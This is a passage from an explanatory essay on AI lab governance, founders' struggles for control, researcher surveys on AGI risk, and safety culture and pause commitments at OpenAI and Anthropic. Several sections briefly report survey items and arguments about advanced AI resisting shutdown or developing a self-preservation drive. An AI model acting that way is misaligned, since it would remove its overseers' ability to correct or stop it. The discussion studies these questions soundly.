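Nathanael Fast, Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues tested a related idea in *Illusory Control* (2009). Some participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, others about a time when someone had power over them, and a control group about something neutral. The researchers then offered them a prize for predicting the roll of a die, and let them choose whether to roll it themselves, though doing so would not improve their odds. Everyone who had written about having power chose to roll, compared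 with 69% of the control group and 58% of those who had written about lacking it.

That experiment had only 38 participants, and larger studies have cast doubt on similar findings. In 2015 Eva Ranehill, Anna Dreber and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on "power posing" with 200 people. Participants who stood or sat in expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but they took no more risks than the others. In 2016 Charles Ebersole and colleagues reported that a large project by many laboratories had also failed to reproduce an effect of power on how well people take someone else's perspective. Neither project repeated the die experiment, but given their results, it is unwise to rely on small studies that briefly make students feel powerful.

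Running a frontier lab gives a founder real power for years, so the effects could be much stronger than those of a writing exercise, or quite different. These experiments are also about people who already have power. If their findings are right, the control a founder gains through confidence may then make him more confident.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders had the opposite problem, because they sold their company before they built anything like AGI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that a separate agreement would put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of such a board. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes a 2015 meeting of DeepMind's safety council at SpaceX, after which Musk decided the council was worthless. He helped found OpenAI later that year.

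DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for more independence. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that they had sought a legal structure like that of a non-profit, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, as competition with OpenAI came to centre on language models, Google put Hassabis in charge of the merged Google DeepMind.

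It is hard to say whether this was an attempt to gain control or to limit it. Independence would have taken control of AGI away from Google's shareholders, but it would also have freed DeepMind's founders from Google. Founders who sell to a large company often come to resent it, whether or not they are trying to build AGI. Instagram's founders, for example, left Facebook in 2018 after disagreements over how independent their app should be. DeepMind's case is different because its founders made arrangements for controlling AGI many years before anyone could build it, when the subject had no commercial value.

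### Structures against control by one person

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to remove anyone, including the chief executive, and in November 2023 it removed Altman. Sutskever, who had questioned Altman's motives in 2017, told the court that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had gathered evidence for the board. He confirmed writing a memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner, a board member at the time, cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman said in court that he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

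Altman was back within five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Sutskever signed their letter because he feared the company would be destroyed. In 2017, Sutskever had rejected Musk's argument that the ability to leave was the founders' greatest power. This suggests Musk was right about how powerful the threat was, but OpenAI's employees used it to restore a leader rather than restrain one. They also had shares that could have lost much of their value, so their loyalty doesn't show that the board had misjudged Altman.

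OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls the company, though Musk argues that the company has sidelined it. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer valued the foundation's assets at about $200 billion and said that two state attorneys general oversee how it uses them, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The attorneys general add a check that staff cannot weaken by threatening to resign. But the board may hesitate to dismiss the chief executive again, because earlier directors lost their seats for doing so.

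Anthropic's founders chose a different design, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they gained the right to appoint a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave trust-appointed directors a majority. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust has also not been tested by a public conflict with Anthropic's founders, the kind of test that OpenAI's board failed.

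Founders who did not want such limits have avoided them. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped that status in 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, which he also runs.

### An ordinary fight over a valuable company?

Struggles between founders are common in companies that have nothing to do with AGI. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), Noam Wasserman found that half of the founders of 212 American start-ups were no longer chief executive when their companies were three years old. Investors had forced many of them out, and he argued that founders usually have to choose between keeping control and getting rich. Musk was OpenAI's largest funder, and by the company's account he told the others that he had suffered before from not having full control. An investor in any new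 company might have asked for a majority for the same reasons.

Musk's later conduct suggests that he wants control over AI in particular. In January 2024 he posted that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, the same share he had called his minimum on OpenAI's board in 2017. He had let his stake fall well below that while Tesla was mainly a car company. But he was hoping for more Tesla shares, so the post was also a pay demand.

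Musk's wish for control did not depend on thinking that he would probably win, because he still wanted it after he became pessimistic. After the talks failed, he tried to bring OpenAI into Tesla, which he already ran. On 1 February 2018 he told Sutskever and Brockman that Tesla was the only path with any hope of competing with Google, and that even then the probability of being a counterweight was small. "It just isn't zero", he wrote. A small chance of shaping something enormous may have been enough to make him want control, or he may prefer to run whatever he pays for.

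The letter of 20 September is harder to explain as ordinary business. Co-founders who want more power usually ask for more shares or board seats, but Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up both if Musk would accept limits on what he could do with AGI. They also risked losing their biggest donor. The journal shows that money and personal dislike gave them other reasons to oppose Musk, and both men became billionaires after he left. But the prospect of wealth had nearly led them to accept his terms. They say they held back when they asked themselves what would happen if the company succeeded.

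## Can taking one's own success seriously make a researcher more careful?

In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had been careless about who would control AGI because it had seemed arrogant to think they might succeed. Other researchers may have made the same mistake, since people who don't expect to succeed have little reason to prepare for success. If so, researchers who came to believe they could succeed might become more careful.

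### "What if we do succeed?"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that AI researchers had pursued human-level AI for decades and hardly ever asked what would happen if they succeeded. He and Peter Norvig had raised the question in 1995, when they ended the first edition of their standard AI textbook with a section called "What if we do succeed?" Russell writes that if an alien civilisation sent an email saying it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, the world would be in uproar, but the prospect of superhuman AI had caused nothing of the kind.

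Russell thinks this neglect matters because success could cause harm. Engineers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective as well as it can. If they leave something people care about out of the objective, a weak machine does little damage, but a very capable one may sacrifice what they left out. Progress in AI then makes the outcome worse, so researchers need to deal with the problem before they succeed.

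Some of Russell's colleagues responded to such warnings by denying that success was possible. In 2016 a panel convened by Stanford University wrote that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". Russell compares these researchers to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises the passengers that the fuel will run out first. Doubting that AGI is possible can give researchers a reason not to ask what would happen if they succeeded. If Russell is right, some may also doubt it because they want to avoid that question.

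Researchers who think their team is unlikely to build AGI have less incentive to take precautions. Suppose a precaution would lower the risk from a team's AGI by one percentage point. If the team has a 10% chance of building AGI, the precaution lowers the overall risk by 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 0.1%, the reduction is 1 in 100,000, and a team that rounds its chance down to zero has no reason to take the precaution. The race model also predicts that teams with better odds take more care, but because they are protecting a prize they expect to win. The researchers Russell describes have not weighed up these incentives, because they have never seriously imagined succeeding.

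### Szilard and Fermi in 1939

Two physicists had this disagreement before the first atomic bomb was built. Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could release four, and the energy would multiply. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In January 1939 news reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Nobody knew yet whether uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, but Szilard assumed it did and urged physicists outside Germany to stop publishing on the subject.

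Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate who had just moved to Columbia University, thought this was absurd. In his posthumous recollections, Szilard says he asked Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi to pass on the warning, and Rabi came back with Fermi's answer: "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if you might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

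Fermi's estimate does not fully explain his position. Even if Szilard was certain, his estimate was only ten times Fermi's, and a tenth of the danger of a German atomic bomb was still a good reason to delay a few papers. Fermi seems to have treated 10% as zero, the mistake Russell describes. But Fermi also believed in open science, while Szilard, a Jewish refugee who had left Berlin in 1933, was thinking about a German bomb from the start. They may have disagreed about the value of secrecy as much as about the odds.

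By March, experiments at Columbia had shown that uranium releases extra neutrons. Szilard and Fermi sent their papers to a journal but asked it to delay publication, which Fermi accepted although he still disagreed. The delay lasted only a few weeks, because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris kept publishing. In April German scientists alerted their government to uranium's military potential. The following year Szilard asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but the result stayed secret. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mistake slowed them.

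Taking the chain reaction seriously made Szilard more careful about what he shared, but it also made him more eager to build the bomb first. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium. The letter led to the first American government funding for the research.

Fermi's later conduct was also mixed. In December 1942, when he fully expected success, he started the first nuclear reactor in small steps, with control rods ready to stop it and a break for lunch partway through. But the reactor stood under the stands of a football stadium in Chicago, because a labour dispute had delayed work on a site outside the city. Fermi had persuaded his superiors that his calculations were reliable enough to run it there, so his confidence that he could control it helped put a large city at risk.

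### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known AI researcher to say that he stopped for safety reasons. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, to build AGI as quickly as possible. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that they would have been disastrous if they had worked at all.

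He writes that he had thought of the future as "indestructible", and this belief, rather than self-doubt, had made him careless. He knew that other technologies could wipe out humanity, but he believed that if people survived, the Singularity would come and would be too intelligent to go wrong. By 2001 he had accepted that AI needed to be "Friendly", his word for AI that is safe and good for people, but he still did not feel that failure was possible. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

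His case therefore does not quite fit the idea that doubt makes people careless. If his account is right, he took success seriously before 2002 but was reckless, because he assumed that a working AGI would be a good one. He became cautious when he started to take failure seriously, and he also became less confident in his own design, since he concluded that he did not yet know how to build AGI safely.

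Yudkowsky also claims that other AGI researchers fear the wrong thing. They can easily imagine reading in the newspaper that someone else has solved the problem, and those with companies can imagine running out of money. He doubts that a fatal mistake of their own is as real to them. As evidence, he says that when he brought up safety, he often heard that anyone who delayed to work on it would lose to projects that ignored it. He used to say this himself. He came to think that the best project in the field could still kill everyone, because being better than its rivals would not make it safe.

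He admits that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking", and his evidence is weak. Researchers may talk about rivals more than about disaster because rivals are the more likely problem, not because they are more vivid. But the claim does describe how someone could believe in their own success and still neglect the danger. In that case, becoming more confident of success would only make them more afraid of losing to a rival.

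The essay also describes a social reason for not stopping. At AGI conferences, a researcher could gain respect by having code or a funded start-up, and would lose it by saying "I'm not ready to write code." AGI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in the comments that working on theory before writing code was normal in universities. That is true of academic AI in general, but someone who had raised money by promising AGI in five years would find it much harder to say they weren't ready to write code.

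### Legg's reply

In the comments, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed with Yudkowsky's strategy. He thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably overlook important problems. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a group that insisted on solving safety first was "unlikely" to win. Yudkowsky's group was small, had chosen a harder version of the problem and allowed itself fewer methods.

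Legg took the danger seriously. He wrote that if someone was going to build a superintelligent machine, he would rather it was one that "will only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible because he thought it was likely to be the only one that mattered.

As a made-up example, suppose rivals' AGI carries a 95% risk of disaster. A group that waits for a perfect solution has a 1% chance of building AGI first, while a group that settles for a 60% risk has a 10% chance.

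| Strategy | Chance of being first | Risk if first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve safety first | 1% | 0% | 94.05% |
| Build with some precautions | 10% | 60% | 91.5% |

On these figures Legg is right, and he would be right as long as the risk from the hurried group's AGI was below 85.5%. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that nobody in a hurry can know that risk. He wrote that until researchers can forget their rivals and the time pressure, they "will not be able to see" what the problem requires. If the hurried group's AGI is as dangerous as everyone else's, the group has gained nothing and has added a competitor to the race. Another commenter, taking a position between the two, wrote that an argument for cutting precautions to beat someone more reckless can be correct, but goes wrong when people apply it "in a biased fashion".

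Legg later called AI his number one risk for the century, but he went on building it. He said in the comments that most AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was "nuts", including those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If his impression was accurate, believing that the field would succeed did not by itself make most researchers of that time worry about the consequences.

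### How much does Yudkowsky's story prove?

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had never been close to building anything. One put the chance of his group achieving AGI at zero, and mocked the idea that only great self-restraint kept it from writing code that could end the world. Another wanted a formal definition of "Friendly" before taking him seriously. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this criticism. He writes that he refused to tell himself he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. But he also refused to excuse himself on the grounds that he had no code, since he had fully intended to write and run it.

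That answer is reasonable as evidence about intentions. But he had much less to lose by stopping than a frontier lab would, since he had no working system, large investors or customers. He was also describing a change from six years earlier, and by 2008 his reputation and his institute's fundraising depended on his new view. People often remember a slow change of mind as a sudden one, and outsiders cannot check what he felt in 2002.

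Yudkowsky's later conduct supports the story. He never again tried to build AGI quickly, and his institute turned to the theory of AI safety and eventually kept most of its research private. However, his warnings made AGI seem more achievable to other people. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Like Szilard, he became careful about his own research, but he may have encouraged some people to pursue AGI by asking them to take success seriously.

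### Do researchers who expect AGI worry more?

Interviews and surveys cover many more people than these stories do. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two leading conferences. At some point in the conversation, 75% said that AGI would happen eventually. Gates then asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also asked about the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

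Researchers who expected AGI were more likely to accept these arguments than those who thought it would never happen. Most who accepted the arguments expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected at least one. This makes sense, because a person who thinks AGI is impossible has no reason to fear it, while someone who expects it may still think engineers will keep it under control.

The interviews cannot show which belief came first. Some people may have rejected AGI because they disliked the argument's conclusion, as Russell suspects of his colleagues. The analysts who categorized the answers also knew what else each person had said, so their expectations could have influenced the results.

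Researchers can accept an argument without acting on it. Of the 73 who expected AGI, only 16 were interested in alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) or already doing it. None of the 21 who thought AGI would never happen were interested, but only five of them gave an answer, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the premise. One reason people gave for staying out was that they were not at the forefront of the relevant research. This is the closest the interviews came to addressing researchers' beliefs about their own chances of building AGI, and it fits Russell's complaint, since people who thought they had little to contribute left the problem to others.

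Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. So asking a researcher to imagine success may change what they do. But these effects were self-reported, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned the commonest objections from 42 of these interviews into statements and surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. About 10% of those he emailed replied. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average answers to four of his statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

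| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers were the most likely to think AGI was achievable and the most worried about it. But people who already fear AGI are more likely to become safety researchers. The safety researchers also made up only about 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from an AI safety fellowship that Field had attended.

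Across the whole sample, Field found that beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some people saw future AI as a tool that its users could switch off, thought the risks were exaggerated and wanted AGI soon. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and preferred to wait. People who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build AGI. Whether people expect to be able to control AGI seems to matter a great deal to how soon they want it.

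In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four passages to read, including Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* and, as a baseline, a news article that did not mention AGI. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing, but no passage changed people's beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 participants reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

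### Inevitable, and the sooner the better?

A much larger survey found that researchers who believed in AGI were more likely to want to hurry. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed nearly 100,000 researchers around the world who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. The survey did not define AGI or specify when it might arrive. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings.

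Of the researchers, 29% agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and about 40% disagreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to agree, and more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

The same group was more worried about catastrophe. When the survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of the first group named hype, compared with 10% of the second. O'Donovan and colleagues treat these answers as a sign that people's present worries depend on the future they imagine. Still, existential risk or alignment was rarely the main worry, even among those who thought AGI inevitable.

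These two results may come from different people, since the published percentages do not show how many researchers both wanted speed and feared extinction. Suppose that out of 100 researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 40 want maximum speed and five others worry most about extinction, while out of 100 who disagree, 20 want maximum speed and one other worries most about extinction. Both attitudes are more common in the first group, even though nobody holds both.

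The word "inevitable" may explain part of the enthusiasm for speed. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, slowing down seems only to delay its benefits. This reasoning is close to the replacement excuse. A researcher can think that AGI is certain to arrive and that their own work makes no difference, which is almost the opposite of thinking they might be the one to build it.

Where researchers work is a rough guide to their chances of building AGI, because companies have built the most capable models. In the University College London survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field's industry respondents were also slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. These results count against the idea that being closer to success makes people more careful, but only weakly, because most AI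 companies are not trying to build AGI and people with a financial interest in AI have other reasons to play down its risks.

Doubt does not always make researchers careless, either. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of an American AI association in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, yet 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly.

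### What AGI projects do about safety

Surveys of individuals mostly reach people who are not trying to build AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, looked for every AGI project instead. Its first survey, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), found 45. Its second, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), searched more widely and found 72. It also found that at least 70 projects had existed in 2017.

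Both surveys relied on what the projects had published. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active on safety if it made a dedicated effort, moderate if it only acknowledged the issue, and dismissive if it argued that the concerns were misguided.

| Position on AGI safety | 45 projects found in 2017 | 70 now known to have existed in 2017 | 72 active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
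| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No clear position | 26 | 39 | 38 |

Only a quarter of the 2020 projects were active on safety, and more than half had no clear public position. So setting out to build AGI did not reliably lead people to work publicly on its dangers. Some of the silent projects may have been careful in private. Also, 30 of the 72 had about five full-time staff or fewer, which would leave little time for separate safety research. But the survey may have given some projects too much credit, because a sentence on a website was enough to count as moderate.

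Baum had found that academic projects, which mostly wanted to advance knowledge, were less likely to be active on safety than corporate ones, which mostly said they wanted to benefit humanity, but in 2020 the gap was small. That year, 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects were active or moderate on safety, compared with five of the 13 purely academic ones, and one more academic project would have closed the gap. The difference was larger when projects were grouped by goal. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 were active or moderate, compared with four of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. A team that thinks about how AGI will affect people may be more likely to notice that it could harm them, though a company can also mention humanity and safety to improve its image.

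DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four largest projects, were doing safety research together. They were also among the most likely to succeed, which fits the idea that researchers are more careful when their odds are better. But they had far more money than most other projects, and their founders had worried about AI before either company had good prospects. Two smaller projects, Monad and Susaro, acknowledged the risks but thought them implausible if people built AGI correctly. Yudkowsky held roughly this view before 2002.

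### Why none of this measures own odds

These studies recorded different beliefs about AGI and different signs of caution, so their results do not contradict one another.

| Study | Belief about AGI | Sign of caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 interviews, 2022 | It will happen eventually | Accepting arguments about its risks | Believers were more likely to accept them |
| University College London survey, 2024 | It is inevitable | Opposing the fastest possible development, or fearing extinction | Believers favoured speed more, but feared extinction more often |
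| Field's survey | It is near enough to matter | Rejecting the view that the risks are overstated | Safety researchers scored highest on both |
| 2020 survey of projects | The team is trying to build it | Public work on safety | A quarter were active |

A person who comes to think AGI is possible has more reason both to hope for its benefits and to fear its dangers. Whether hope or fear influences them more probably depends on whether they expect to be able to control AGI and whether they think their own restraint would change anything. Expecting AGI may therefore be almost necessary for worrying about it, but not enough to make anyone slow down.

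None of the studies asked respondents how likely their own team was to build AGI. A professor who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 may put their own chance of building it at zero. The surveys of individuals would have recorded Carmack's confidence about the timing of AGI but not his doubt that he would build it himself. The survey of projects comes closest to measuring this belief because its subjects were trying to build AGI, but people may try even when they think they are unlikely to succeed, as Carmack did.

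A survey experiment like Hill and Stein's could test the question more directly. It could describe a project to AI researchers and ask how long they would spend on safety tests before the next training run. The project's chance of building AGI first would vary, while the number of rivals and the size of the prize would stay the same. The experiment would still measure only what people say they would do, but it would separate the effect of their own odds from the effect of believing that somebody will build AGI, which the existing surveys cannot do.

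## What happens to a lab's safety culture when its people think AGI is near?

Safety culture means the habits that determine whether people in an organisation report problems, question plans and can stop the work. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. Operators at the plant had switched off safety systems to finish a test. A later review placed more blame on the reactor's design, but the idea of safety culture spread to aviation, medicine and eventually AI.

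Researchers can keep their beliefs about AGI to themselves, but their colleagues, and sometimes outsiders, can see how a lab handles a warning.

### Lessons from reactors and aircraft

Research on accidents suggests four habits to look for, the first of which is reporting problems. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. More reports do not necessarily mean more mistakes. In a 1996 study of medication errors in hospitals, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams recorded more errors, probably because their nurses were less afraid to admit them.

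Junior staff also need to be able to question a plan. On a foggy runway in Tenerife in 1977, a KLM flight engineer asked whether another jumbo jet was still in the way. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, insisted that it was not and continued the take-off. The collision killed 583 people, and airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains.

Someone must also be able to stop the work. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. The engineers later said they had felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when NASA normally asked for proof that it was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified a more gradual cause, which she called the normalisation of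 deviance. Hot gas had damaged the rockets' seals on earlier flights, and each safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable.

The fourth habit is letting outsiders check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the plant's owner cannot choose or dismiss them.

Thinking that AGI is near could affect each of these habits in either direction:

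| Habit | How it could weaken | How it could strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting problems | A report could delay the lab when delay seems most costly | Staff expect small faults to have larger consequences |
| Questioning plans | Doubt looks like disloyalty to a historic mission | Staff see more reason to argue about the plan |
| Stopping the work | Managers fear losing a lead of a few weeks | Managers fear losing control of a powerful system |
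| Outside checks | The lab fears leaks, or thinks nobody else understands the problem | The lab wants rivals to accept the same checks |

Believing that AGI is near could make a lab's staff more or less willing to halt work over a safety warning, because it raises both the harm they expect from halting and the harm they expect from ignoring a real problem. Suppose a halt does the lab 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real problem does 10. Staff should then halt whenever they think a warning has more than a 10% chance of being real. If the belief raises those harms to 10 and 30, they would need to be more than 33% sure before halting. If it raises them to 3 and 100 instead, 3% is enough. Yudkowsky thought that AGI researchers could imagine a rival's success more easily than a fatal mistake of their own. If he is right, they will tend to overestimate the harm from a halt.

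Altman has also written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things" (Euronews, 2026). He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. That might limit any one person's power, but it would not help an employee who wants to halt a training run.

### A promise to step aside

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to later agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

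Brockman had written something similar in private that January, in his reply to Musk's prediction of certain failure. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, adding that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, these lines appear under the heading "Moral high ground". Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote that OpenAI needed to communicate this outlook, so he valued it partly for OpenAI's reputation, though he may well have meant it too.

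If "success" means being first, the Charter's promise would do nothing in a close race, which is the situation that worried the people who wrote it. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within two years and three labs are equally likely to build it first. Each lab has a one-in-three chance, so none reaches the trigger. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether it is ahead. A lab that overrates its own chances, or was founded on distrust of its rivals, is unlikely to decide to step aside.

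OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but its new principles, published that April, do not mention stepping aside, according to Euronews. In them, the company acknowledges that it "is a much larger force in the world" than it used to be. The omission does not withdraw the promise, but an employee who thinks the clause should apply has less to appeal to than before. After Brockman said in September that AGI had arguably arrived at OpenAI, the company could also say that nobody else had got close before it did.

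### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

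The policy did change how Anthropic acted. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and answers. The company had left the safeguards for much more capable models largely undefined, because those models were still several generations away.

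On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of the policy without the promise to pause. Its announcement explains the change at length without using the word "pause". One reason Anthropic gives is that its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also says that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. On the last point it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

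Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than tying themselves to the mast. In Homer, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. A promise to pause is similarly useful because a lab will be most tempted to continue when its models are most capable.

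Anthropic's defence is reasonable. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it argues that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely still think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

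The timing supports the idea that promises to pause are easier to make when powerful AI seems far away. In 2023 a pause was a distant possibility, and its conditions were undefined. By 2026 Anthropic could see what it might have to give up in a pause, and it chose to rewrite the policy before its models reached the higher levels. However, rivals had also become much stronger by then, so competition could also explain the timing.

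The new policy relies more on public reporting. Anthropic sets itself safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and publicly grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks from its models. It must have outside experts review the report in some circumstances, though the company said in February that its current models did not yet require this. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

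### What staff have said

OpenAI's staff had complained about its safety culture before 2026. Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements.

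On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They argued that AI companies have a financial incentive to avoid effective oversight. They also said whistleblower laws did not protect them well enough, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline.

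One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. The others may have signed the letter for different reasons. The letter shows that some staff thought they could not safely report problems, but not that the approach of AGI had made this worse, since many companies use similar agreements.

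The 2026 resignations were more directly about speed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought researchers saw the danger but continued because a competitor would otherwise go faster.

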